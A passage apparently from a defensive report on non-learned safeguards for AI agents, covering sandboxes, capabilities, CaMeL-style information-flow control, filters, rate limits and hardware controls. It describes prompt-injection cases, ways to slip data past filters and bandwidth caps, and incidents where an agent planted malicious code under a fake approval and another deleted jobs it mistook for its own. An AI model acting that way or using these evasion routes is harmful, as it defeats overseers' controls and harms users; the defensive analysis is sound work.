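Across all three products, the widely used components held up, including gVisor, the hypervisors and seccomp, a Linux filter for requests to the kernel. The parts Anthropic wrote itself were weaker, and its network filter once let data leave through an approved destination. None of the widely used components is small enough for the complete analysis Anderson required, but they have survived years of attacks, which is weaker but still useful evidence of their security.

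Isolation can also interfere with other safeguards. Companies found that their security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, and Anthropic could offer them only logs to read afterwards.

### Permissions on tools and credentials

A sandbox can keep the invoice agent away from the customer list, but it has to let the agent request payments, because that is the agent's job. Limits on payments have to come from the permissions on the payment tool and the agent's credentials.

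One way to grant an agent a permission is to give it a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. A good capability for an agent is narrow and easy to revoke. Cowork's virtual machine receives a token for a single session, with fewer permissions than the user has, and Anthropic can revoke the token without affecting the user's access.

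In a security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions had come from the user, so the learned safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's network access and on the files it could read would have stopped the theft. The file limits would have kept the agent from obtaining the credentials at all.

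*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a "lethal trifecta" of permissions: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. One proposed precaution is never to give an agent all three at once. The invoice agent has all three, because it reads strangers' documents, consults company records and sends money. The company could reduce the danger by allowing payments only to approved accounts.

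The payment that the company approves must also be the payment that the bank receives. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, designed a system for this and illustrated it with an agent that sends invoices to an approver. When the agent reads an invoice, a trusted gateway stores the original and returns a reference number with a short summary, such as the supplier, amount and due date. The agent plans with these and proposes an action. The gateway then writes out the complete request in a fixed format and computes a keyed fingerprint of it:

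h = HMAC(k, request)

Here k is a secret key that the agent does not have, and HMAC is a standard function whose output, the fingerprint, changes if any part of the request changes. A policy engine approves the fingerprint. A separate executor, the only component that can perform the action, recomputes the fingerprint and checks that the approval is unused. If a hijacked agent changes the recipient after approval, the fingerprints no longer match and the executor blocks the action.

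Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents perform 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings while exposed to hidden instructions meant to redirect them. With GPT-4o mini, a small model released in 2024, SecureClaw reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 31.5% to 0.6%. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 61% of the tasks with SecureClaw and 70% without protection.

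Fixed code writes the summaries and cuts each text field to 512 characters, but a short hidden instruction might still reach the agent. A payment to the fraudster's account would fail if the policy allowed only approved accounts. But if the policy permits a £4,900 payment to the usual supplier, the executor will make that payment exactly as requested. Ma and Schmid do not claim that every permitted action is what the user wanted.

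### Tagging data by its origin

The permissions described so far check only the request itself. A request to pay a certain account looks the same whether the account number came from the company's records or from hidden white text in an invoice. Information-flow control distinguishes the two by tagging each piece of data with its source and keeping the tag whenever a program copies or combines the data.

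Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, illustrate this with two marks, U for untrusted and S for secret. A value can carry neither mark, one of them or both. If a program computes a new value from x and y, the result carries the marks of both:

tag(result) = tag(x) ∪ tag(y)

A fixed rule at each sensitive tool then limits what the tagged data may influence. The payment tool might reject any account number marked U, and the email tool might refuse to send anything marked S outside the company. Neither rule depends on recognising an attack. For example, an account number from an invoice is marked U even if it looks harmless.

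The tags must also apply to actions that depend on tagged data. Suppose a program sends an outsider the word "rich" only if the customer's bank balance is above some threshold. The word itself is not secret, but an outsider who receives it learns something about the balance. A careful system therefore marks everything that happens inside such a branch as S.

Untrusted tags spread easily to other data. If the agent takes a supplier's name from an invoice and uses it to look up an account in the company's own records, the account becomes untrusted too, because the invoice determined which account came back. A rule against paying untrusted accounts would then block payments to honest suppliers. Systems that use tags often need a way to declare an untrusted value acceptable, and attackers may be able to exploit each such declaration.

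### CaMeL, step by step

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), a system that combines information-flow control with a division of labour between two language models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains in detail how it works. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay the May invoice from a supplier called Harlow Paper.

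1. A "privileged" model reads the clerk's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python, without having seen the invoice.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan and calls the tools. Each result gets a tag that records where it came from and who may read it.
3. When the plan needs something from the invoice, the interpreter passes the text to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools. It can only return a value, such as a total.
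4. The interpreter stores that value with the invoice's tag, and the privileged model never reads it.
5. Before each tool call, a short policy function examines the tags on the inputs and allows or denies the call.

In simplified form, the plan might be:

```
invoice = read_attachment("Harlow Paper", "May")
total   = ask_quarantined_model("What is the total?", invoice)
account = look_up_account("Harlow Paper")
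send_money(account, total)
```

The instruction to upload the customer list has no effect, because the plan has no line that uploads anything and the quarantined model cannot add one. The fraudster's account is not used either, because the plan takes the account number from the company's records, using a name that the clerk supplied. If the plan had taken the number from the invoice instead, its tag would have shown the source and a policy could have blocked the payment.

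But the hidden text may still cause the quarantined model to return £4,900 as the total. Garby and colleagues wrote a version of the payment tool for their own system that requires a trusted recipient but not a trusted amount, so the inflated payment would go through. One example rule in *CaMeLoT* also refuses untrusted amounts. That rule would stop the £4,900 payment, but also an honest £490 one, since both totals come from the invoice. The company could avoid this problem by taking the amount from its own purchase order.

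CaMeL's security depends on the interpreter, the policies and the tags on each data source. It also assumes that the user's request can be trusted, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies as a gap. If the clerk pasted in a fraudster's prompt, as the employee in Anthropic's exercise did, the privileged model would write a plan to carry it out.

### What the protection costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that, in the original AgentDojo results, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance. Garby and colleagues report that two injections succeeded. In one, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a document, which the attacker had altered. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review that contained the attacker's text, and the benchmark counted the quotation as a successful attack.

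A later test found equally strong security but far more unfinished tasks. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but with each of the two models tested it completed only 18 of the 48 runs without attacks. Switching the policies off roughly doubled the number of completed runs but let some attacks through.

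Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on all four AgentDojo settings without attacks, and it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. Some failures came from poor planning by the model, which a stronger model might avoid, but a stronger model would not help much where the policy forbids the task itself. In banking, CaMeL and the extended version that Nikolaou and colleagues built blocked the same six of the 16 tasks. Some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and then act on what it contains, which the policies are meant to prevent. Paying invoices is therefore close to the worst case for CaMeL, unless the company's own records can supply the account and the amount.

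Much of the security comes from writing the plan first, even without tags. Garby and colleagues examined the 144 pairs of a banking task and an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call or file that a legitimate plan would never include. The tags matter mainly for the other 47, in which the plan already contains a step that the attacker could misuse.

In one surprising exception, the task was to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the privileged model sometimes wrote a plan that read each instruction and called whichever tool was named in it. With the policies off, an attacker could then control the agent through the file, much as if CaMeL were not there.

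### Successors to CaMeL

CaMeL's interpreter is far smaller than an operating system, but Garby and colleagues still found errors in how it tracks secret data. In one of their examples, a plan sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false only if the customer's balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if that change runs. When the balance is high, the variable stays unmarked, and an email can reveal its value. They found another leak in the ordinary code around the interpreter, because that code retries a plan after a failure. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about the secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

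Their alternative is a small programming language for agents, with tags built in. They proved that every program in the language has a property called noninterference, and verified the proof with the proof checker Lean. Roughly, if a run finishes, changing a secret cannot change the probabilities of anything an outsider is allowed to see, and untrusted data cannot influence trusted results. The proof applies to the interpreter that actually runs the agent. This system comes closer to Anderson's third requirement than any other described here, although the company must still tag its data correctly and write sensible policies.

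An agent that Garby and colleagues built in this language completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on. Only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because the new agent had somewhat looser policies and could declare untrusted data trusted. Both successful attacks exploited such a declaration. The user had asked the agent to make a payment using the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. When the agent could not make such declarations, it blocked the attack but completed fewer tasks.

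*CaMeLoT* keeps CaMeL's design and adds a check before the plan runs. It converts the plan into a diagram of every path that the program could take, then uses a standard verification tool to test rules about the order of events. A company could require, for example:

AG(send_money ⇒ order_checked)

AG means "always, on every path", so the rule rejects any plan that could pay an invoice before comparing it with the order. CaMeL's own policies check one tool call at a time and cannot easily express this rule. If a plan fails, the tool returns a path that breaks the rule, and the privileged model tries to repair the plan.

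Nikolaou and colleagues tested seven unsafe plans for a computer security team, such as one that disconnected a machine without approval. The advance check in *CaMeLoT* caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They chose rules that CaMeL was not designed to express, so the result shows that the check works but not how often it would be needed. The check cannot test facts that emerge only while the plan is running. It could fully reproduce 22 of the 28 security policies that CaMeL uses on AgentDojo.

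Other weaknesses appear when several agents work together. Suppose one agent reads the inbox, another makes the payments and a third coordinates them, each with its own copy of CaMeL. The coordinator might copy text from the invoice into its request to the payment agent, whose privileged model would then read the fraudster's words as part of a trusted request. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, demonstrated this with three agents handling job applications. A hidden instruction in a database passed through two of them and led the last to email the applicants' details to an outsider.

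Their solution gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with CaMeL's policies switched off. Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and never with the new channels. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the benchmark may now be too easy to show much difference for the strongest models.

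The same study suggests that planning before seeing the data can reduce task completion less with better models. On a separate set of industrial tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Adding the separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models.

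Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way, because where to click depends on what is on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to such agents, but the extended system needs considerably more computation. The system fixes its plan in advance, but a quarantined model still has to find the right button in an image that an attacker may have altered. Further models check the result, but they also failed on a carefully altered image.

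## Text rules, rate limits and hardware controls

A permission system controls whether the invoice agent may send emails or make payments. Once the agent has permission, other barriers can check the text it sends, track how much it does, or limit what its equipment can physically do.

| Barrier | What it measures | What happens at the limit | What it guarantees if it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list or pattern | Characters in a message | The filter blocks the message | No message containing that exact pattern gets through |
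| Known-file matching | A file's digital fingerprint | The filter blocks the file | No exact copy of a listed file gets through |
| Format check | Whether a value has a fixed form | The check rejects the value | The recipient gets only values of that form |
| Rate limit | A count or total over time | The system refuses or delays further requests | The total stays within the cap |
| One-way link | Nothing | No limit to pass | No data travels backwards over the link |
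| Physical disconnection | Nothing | No limit to pass | No data travels over a network |
| Power cut-off | Whatever triggers the switch | The switch removes the power | The equipment behind the switch stops |
| On-chip control | Location, amount of computation or a licence | The chip reports the problem or refuses to run | Depends on the chip's software and casing |

Each of these guarantees covers something that simple equipment can measure or prevent, not harm itself. A guarantee's value depends on how closely that thing is tied to the harm.

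### Word lists and patterns

Suppose the company blocks every outgoing email that contains the phrase "customer list". The filter compares characters, so it will catch that phrase every time, no matter how persuasive the hidden instruction that made the agent write it. But the agent could get the same data past the filter by writing "client roster", misspelling or translating the phrase, or replacing one letter with a Cyrillic letter that looks identical. If each word in a ten-word sentence has three possible wordings, the sentence has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions, and the company would have to add all of them to the filter.

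Defenders can undo some of these tricks by removing extra spaces and replacing look-alike letters before checking the text, but this doesn't catch synonyms. Adding synonyms to the list catches a few more leaks but also blocks more legitimate email. Banning the word "client", for example, would block routine messages from sales staff. Word lists are probably more useful against accidents than attacks, because a clerk who attaches the wrong document isn't trying to disguise it.

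A pattern describes a whole family of texts, such as payment card numbers. Most card numbers have 16 digits and a built-in check. Starting from the right, the filter doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The sum for a valid number is a multiple of ten, such as 30 for the test number 4111 1111 1111 1111. About one random number in ten passes, so the check removes most false alarms from other numbers, such as order numbers. An agent can still get a card number past the filter by spelling out the digits or splitting them between two emails.

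### Matching known files

Exact matching is very reliable when the dangerous item is already known. SHA-256, a standard function, turns any file into a 256-bit fingerprint with about 10⁷⁷ possible values. If a company lists the fingerprints of a million forbidden files, the chance that an unrelated file matches one of them is about 1 in 10⁷¹. The filter works without interpreting the files' contents, and its result doesn't depend on who sends them or why.

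Changing a single character gives a completely different fingerprint, so the customer list would get through if someone added one customer or saved it in another format. Looser matching can tolerate small changes, but it occasionally produces false matches. Online services use it to find known images of child abuse even after someone has resized them. Some of these systems compute the fingerprint with a neural network, as Apple's NeuralHash did, so they are learned safeguards even though they compare fingerprints against a fixed list.

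Exact matching works better against altered programs when the list names what is allowed. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes such a control on employees' computers, which run only approved programs. An altered copy of a malicious program will not be on the list, so it will not run. Anthropic claimed only that this control, together with software that monitors the device, blocks less sophisticated malware. An approved program can also do harm if, for example, the list includes the Python interpreter and an attacker is able to give it a malicious script.

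### Format checks

A format check restricts what anyone can enter, whereas a word list tries to pick out bad messages from everything someone could write. If the payment tool accepts an amount only as a number between 0.01 and 5,000.00 with two decimal places, the field has 500,000 possible values. The fraudster cannot use it to send an instruction to upload the customer list, however the instruction is worded.

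Choosing one of 500,000 values conveys about 19 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A 512-character free-text field, like those in SecureClaw's summaries, can hold more than 3,000 bits, which is enough for a detailed instruction.

The same limits also restrict how much data an agent can leak. Suppose a hijacked agent hides customer data in the amounts of its payments, and an accomplice can see them. Twenty payments a day could carry at most about 380 bits, so a one-megabyte customer list would take nearly 58 years to send.

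A format check does not establish that a value is true. If the real total is £490, a false total of £4,900 still passes. The program that checks a value and the one that uses it must also interpret it the same way. A German supplier may write one thousand five hundred as 1.500, which a British program would read as one and a half.

Some jobs, such as explaining to a supplier why a payment is late, also need free text. The company could give the agent a few standard letters with blanks for the invoice number and date, and leave unusual questions to the clerk.

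### Limits on calls, spending and actions

A rate limit can cap an agent's payments, its calls to an outside service, or the number of files it deletes. Total payments will stay under the cap even if the agent makes every payment for a bad reason.

The details of the counting matter. A limit of £5,000 per calendar day allows the agent to spend £5,000 just before midnight and another £5,000 just after. Many systems avoid this with a "token bucket", an allowance that refills at a steady rate r up to a maximum b. Over any period of length t,

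total spending ≤ b + r × t

If the agent's spending allowance is capped at £1,000 and refills at £4,000 a day, the agent can spend up to £5,000 in a day, but only about £1,006 in any two minutes. If the company checks its accounts once a week, a hijacked agent could spend at most £29,000 before someone noticed. Without the weekly check, the losses would continue indefinitely, though more slowly than with no rate limit.

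All copies of the agent must also share one counter. If ten copies each have their own, the effective limit is ten times as high.

### A terabyte through a narrow exit

AI developers can use a rate limit to protect a model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. But the weights of a large model take up a lot of space, which makes them slow to move through a narrow connection. One terabyte is 1,000 gigabytes, so with a cap of one gigabyte a day:

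1,000 GB ÷ 1 GB per day = 1,000 days

Over a connection of ten gigabits per second, the same theft would take about 13 minutes. The cap works if the developer discovers the theft before it is complete, and nearly three years is plenty of time to do so.

A thief can cut the thousand days to 250 by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the file a quarter of the size, usually with some loss of quality. If the building has four exits, each with its own cap, using all of them reduces the time to about 63 days. An employee who carries the weights out on a hard drive avoids the cap.

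The developer's own traffic is a bigger difficulty, because the computers that hold the weights also have to answer customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights take up one terabyte and the provider sends a billion replies a day, each of five kilobytes. The replies total five terabytes, so a cap on all outgoing traffic would have to allow enough data for five copies of the weights a day. Capping each server separately works better. If 10,000 servers share the traffic evenly, each needs to send only half a gigabyte a day. A thief would then need 2,000 days to copy the weights through one server, but only about five hours through all of them.

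Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It considered them preliminary and more experimental than its other security measures. The limits apply to data leaving the environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block a transfer when traffic is unusual. Anthropic expected the caps to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights unnoticed, even after breaking into much of the company's network. It did not say how low they already were. Setting the limits brought an early benefit by forcing the company to find out how data was leaving its systems.

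The bandwidth limits were still in place in February 2026, when Anthropic listed them first among ten notable protections for its weights, which it described as several terabytes in size. Anthropic said the limits make large thefts slower and easier to detect, but it did not claim that its protections would stop the most capable state attackers. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account, the company's second risk report, released that August, lists the limits again but redacts caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how well the limits work.

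### When one action is enough

A rate limit bounds damage only if each unit it counts can do little harm. A gigabyte can hold 50 million 20-character passwords, so the cap that delays the theft of a model for years would not noticeably delay the theft of a password. The cloud credentials that Claude Code sent out in Anthropic's security exercise would also have fitted easily within the cap.

Agents can do serious harm in very few steps. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In ten of the runs, according to ai.rud.is, the models took a total of 19 distinct actions against real targets on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix, submitted it to an open-source project, and used a second account to make the change look approved. The agent needed to submit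 the code only once, so a rate limit would not have prevented the attempt unless it blocked all submissions.

Changing what a rate limit counts sometimes helps. The same account describes an agent at Anthropic that deleted a large number of computing jobs, apparently because it mistook them for its own. If one command can delete a thousand jobs, a cap on commands does little, but a cap on deleted jobs would limit the damage. No choice of unit helps with the malicious bug fix, because a single one is enough to cause harm.

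### When the use is spread over many accounts

A company that sells access to a model usually limits how fast each account can use it. An attacker can multiply that limit by using more accounts.

Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, and developers often do it with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) documents how three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, distilled Claude without permission. They collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. If each account was active for a month, that is about 22 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer might easily exceed. The companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those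 of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

Later figures are more extreme. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports that Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to send nearly 300,000 customer requests to Claude in one ten-day period, an average of fewer than six requests per account per day. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August risk report puts the minimum size of a successful distillation attack at roughly 10,000 transcripts. A network of 20,000 accounts could collect that many if half of them made one request each, so no per-account limit that still allowed normal use would stop it.

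The bandwidth cap does not help either, because the stolen material leaves in ordinary replies to customers. Even at ten kilobytes each, 16 million exchanges come to only 160 gigabytes, a fraction of the size of the weights.

Account limits are effective only if a company makes accounts expensive or links related ones. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the amount of data harvested by about 90–99%. Much of this reduction seems to have come from a learned safeguard. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, the extraction of Claude's reasoning fell by a factor of 10 to 100 after Anthropic introduced a classifier. The company also set stricter limits for persistent offenders and stopped new accounts from editing Claude's earlier context.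 These fixed rules depend on something else to identify the offenders. Anthropic expected the attackers to adapt and had not yet seen a very sophisticated, sustained attempt to get around the new defences.

### One-way links, air gaps and power switches

Rate limits usually run in software, so an attacker who controls the computer can raise them. Some hardware controls can't be changed through software. A one-way link, or data diode, typically has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so no software error can send data back along the fibre. Nuclear plants use such links to pass readings to office computers without letting anyone in the office send commands to the plant.

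The direction of a one-way link determines what it protects. If data can only enter the building that holds a model's weights, a thief cannot send the weights out over that link. The fraudster's invoice and its hidden instructions could still enter, but the agent inside could not pay that invoice or any other. If data can only leave, the link can carry logs to a monitoring system that the agent cannot tamper with. Ordinary network software relies on the recipient to confirm that each piece of data has arrived. A one-way link cannot carry the confirmation, so the sender usually repeats the data or adds error-correcting information.

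An air gap physically disconnects a system from the network, which amounts to a bandwidth limit of zero. People still carry files across such gaps. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, probably reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz on removable drives.

Anthropic has considered air gaps for its model weights since at least 2025. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much they would slow its work, but had put little effort into the accompanying physical security. It planned to run some of its models in isolated environments "in the near future", but these were not yet a working safeguard.

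A power switch can stop the equipment behind it whatever the software is doing. It cannot reverse a payment or delete a copy of the model stored elsewhere, and stopping a running model safely is a separate problem. The switch also needs a trigger, and if that trigger is a button, the protection depends on someone noticing the trouble in time. Many data centres switch power remotely through units that contain small networked computers, which an attacker might be able to reach.

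### Proposed controls inside AI chips

Data diodes, air gaps and power switches are established technology. More ambitious proposals would build controls into the chips that train and run AI models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out one such design for ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. These guarantees, or flexHEGs, would put a small supervising processor next to each AI chip and seal both in a secure enclosure.

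*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the supervisor as watching every instruction and data transfer. The supervisor could limit the total computation or the size of a training dataset, and prove to outsiders that the chip had followed the rules without revealing the owner's data. The paper calls flexHEGs conceptual. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, considered both building the parts into new chips and adding them to existing ones. One option reuses the controller that already connects a chip to the network.

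*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also recommends pursuing two simpler mechanisms in parallel. With offline licensing, a chip would need a digital licence for a certain amount of work. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, with a licence for 10²¹ operations, would run for about eleven and a half days and then stop until it received another. Losing contact with the issuer would eventually stop the chip, much as losing power trips a reactor channel. The other mechanism, the "fixed set", would allow fast connections only within a fixed group of chips, to prevent anyone from combining them into a much larger system.

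All of these controls would measure computation, and its purpose is hard to infer from such measurements. A limit could prevent an unauthorised training run of a certain size, but a chip running the invoice agent would perform much the same operations for an honest payment as for a fraudulent one. Reactor designers can usually assume that the plant's owner wants the backup to work, whereas the chip's owner may be the person the control is meant to restrain, and may have months to open the enclosure.

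### Checking where a chip is

The nearest thing to a deployed on-chip control checks location. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have found ways around the restrictions. To locate a chip, a trusted server at a known place can send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance from the server is limited by

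distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip's reply reaches the server within 10 milliseconds of the server's request, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer. The chip must sign its reply with a secret key, because otherwise a different computer near the server could answer for it.

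Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, already offers a tool called Fleet Intelligence that reports which chips a customer has and where they are. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, and Nvidia will require some overseas cloud companies to use it.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would go further. It would require chipmakers to track their advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspected that prohibited users had obtained them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista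 que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Nvidia had privately said it could comply, according to Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass. If passed, the Act would only help the government locate chips, not switch them off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting.

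### Firmware is software

The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would accept on-site audits, or timed messages that use "secure software or firmware enabled mechanisms", so the location check need not be hardwired. Firmware, the software stored in a device to operate its hardware, can contain programming errors like any other program. Chips that run the same version will usually share those errors, as the load sequencers at Turkey Point did.

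A separate supervising processor does not remove the problem. Most Intel PC chips contain one, called the Management Engine, which runs its own firmware. In 2017, Intel disclosed flaws that could let an attacker run unauthorised programs on it, below the operating system and largely undetectable from it. The supervising processor in a flexHEG would need very careful design to avoid similar flaws.

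Updates can correct such errors, but they also give attackers another way to tamper with the chip. A chip normally accepts new firmware only if it carries the manufacturer's digital signature, so someone who stole the signing key could replace the rules on every chip that relies on that key. Making the firmware permanent prevents remote tampering, but it also prevents repairs.

Engineers could move the simplest checks from firmware into fixed circuits, such as one that counts operations and stops the chip at a set total. Such a circuit would be much closer than firmware to Sizewell B's Laddics, and small enough to test thoroughly. It could not verify a dataset's size or adopt a newly agreed rule, so the flexHEG proposal includes a programmable processor.

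## How far these barriers differ from learned safeguards

Suppose the company also buys a learned classifier that reads the invoice agent's messages and proposed actions and blocks any that look harmful. Each of the five kinds of barrier could back up this classifier, as the Laddics at Sizewell B back up the computers. The NRC's seven attributes can help check how different each barrier is from the classifier, although engineers devised them for reactors and they fit software imperfectly.

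When the NRC recorded how plants use diversity, it separated differences that designers had chosen from those inherent in the design. The table below labels a difference "inherent" if it comes with that kind of barrier and "by choice" if the company has to arrange it.

| Difference from the classifier | Text filter | Sandbox | Permission system | Rate limit | Hardware control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
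| Design | Inherent | Inherent | Inherent | Inherent | Inherent, often larger |
| Equipment manufacturer | By choice | By choice | By choice | By choice | By choice |
| Logic-processing equipment | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Usually inherent |
| Functional | None, except format checks | Inherent | Inherent | Inherent | Inherent |
| Life-cycle | By choice | By choice | By choice | By choice | By choice |
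| Logic | Inherent | Inherent | Inherent | Inherent | Inherent |
| Signal | None | Inherent | Partial | Inherent | Depends on the trigger |

### How the barriers reach a decision

All five barriers differ from the classifier in design, because none of them gets its behaviour from training. But the four software barriers, like the classifier, are programs on digital computers, so Preckshot's ranking puts them in the second-best kind of design diversity, different approaches within one technology. Hardware such as a one-way link or a simple power switch reaches the top rank, but an on-chip control that runs firmware does not.

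A rate limit and a learned classifier use different logic, so a gap in the classifier's training data has no effect on how the rate limit adds up payments.

Software barriers and large learned classifiers may share some hardware. The classifiers usually run on AI chips and the barriers on ordinary processors, but a classifier also needs an ordinary processor to pass it each message and act on the result, and this may be the same processor that runs the barrier.

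The other two differences depend on what the company buys and whom it employs. Cowork's first version relied on the hypervisors built into macOS and Windows, and neither Apple nor Microsoft trained Claude. A company that gets its classifier, filter and permission system as a package from one AI developer doesn't have this difference in makers. Even an on-chip control may come from the maker of the chip that runs the classifier. Life-cycle diversity is also easy to lose, for example if one small team sets up and maintains every safeguard.

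### What the barriers do and what they see

A word list does the same job as a learned classifier, checking each message and blocking it if it is unacceptable. A sandbox, a permission system and a rate limit restrict what the agent can reach, do or spend, whether or not its messages look harmful. Format checks are an exception among text filters because they limit what anyone can express in a field.

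Learned and non-learned safeguards differ less in function if they stop an action in the same way. In Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic sends tool calls through intermediary programs called proxies, which enforce the network and file rules and can also have a classifier inspect what a tool returns. A tool call that bypassed the proxy could escape both kinds of safeguard, much as jammed control rods would defeat both protection systems at Sizewell B. A payment limit that the company's bank enforces would still work.

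The word list and the classifier also both read the text of the invoice, which the same program may have extracted from the file. If that program skips a page, neither safeguard can catch what is on it. A sandbox receives different information, such as file names and network addresses, and a rate limit keeps a running total.

A permission system is partly independent of a learned classifier. It checks the account number and amount in the agent's payment request, which the classifier may also read, but it ignores any explanation around them. Comparing the request with the company's own purchase order would add a more independent signal.

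A power switch stops an AI agent only when something triggers it. If a classifier already in use triggers the switch, the company has another way to stop the agent but no new way to detect trouble.

A word list is therefore the weakest of these backups, even though its design differs from that of a learned safeguard. It is like a Laddic that shares a sensor with the computer it is supposed to back up.

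A barrier can also become more like a learned safeguard over time. Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each risky step, and users approved about 93% of the requests. Anthropic then introduced an automatic mode, in which classifiers make some of these decisions instead. Where a classifier decides, the permission system is a learned safeguard, although the product may look much the same to the user.

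### The planted prompt

The best evidence that these differences matter comes from Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, in which a planted prompt led Claude Code to send out an employee's credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic used the same prompt each time, so the result does not mean that 96% of attacks would succeed. On a prompt-injection benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. A learned safeguard can fail rarely on average and still fail almost every time on one particular prompt, like a program with a bug that only certain inputs trigger.

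Running more copies of the model would hardly have helped, because the request came from the user. In Anthropic's view, a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing. Another learned safeguard that relied on the user's wishes would probably have failed too. A rule that blocks connections to unlisted addresses works the same way no matter who requests them.

Anthropic did not report repeating the exercise with such a rule in place. It inferred that only controls on the environment would have held from how those controls work. This inference is fairly safe as long as the outside address is not on the approved list and the agent cannot change the list.

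The prompt could also have spread to other agents. Staff posted it in Anthropic's internal Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. A single message might have misled several agents running on similar models. Anthropic added a distinctive piece of text to the discussion so that staff would notice if an agent picked it up.

### Shared servers and operating systems

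Two very different safeguards can still fail together if they run on the same machine. Preckshot's method first divides a system into blocks. A block is the smallest part of the system whose internal failures, including software errors, can credibly be expected to stay inside it. For example, a computer whose circuit boards share a power supply and a data connection is a single block. Preckshot told analysts to assume that when a block fails, all its outputs go wrong in the most harmful credible way.

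The company could analyse the invoice agent in the same way. If one server runs the word list, the spending counter and the program that calls the classifier, all three belong to one block. A fault in that server could disable them all, so the company should not count them as three independent safeguards. If the bank keeps its own count of the payments, that count belongs to a separate block.

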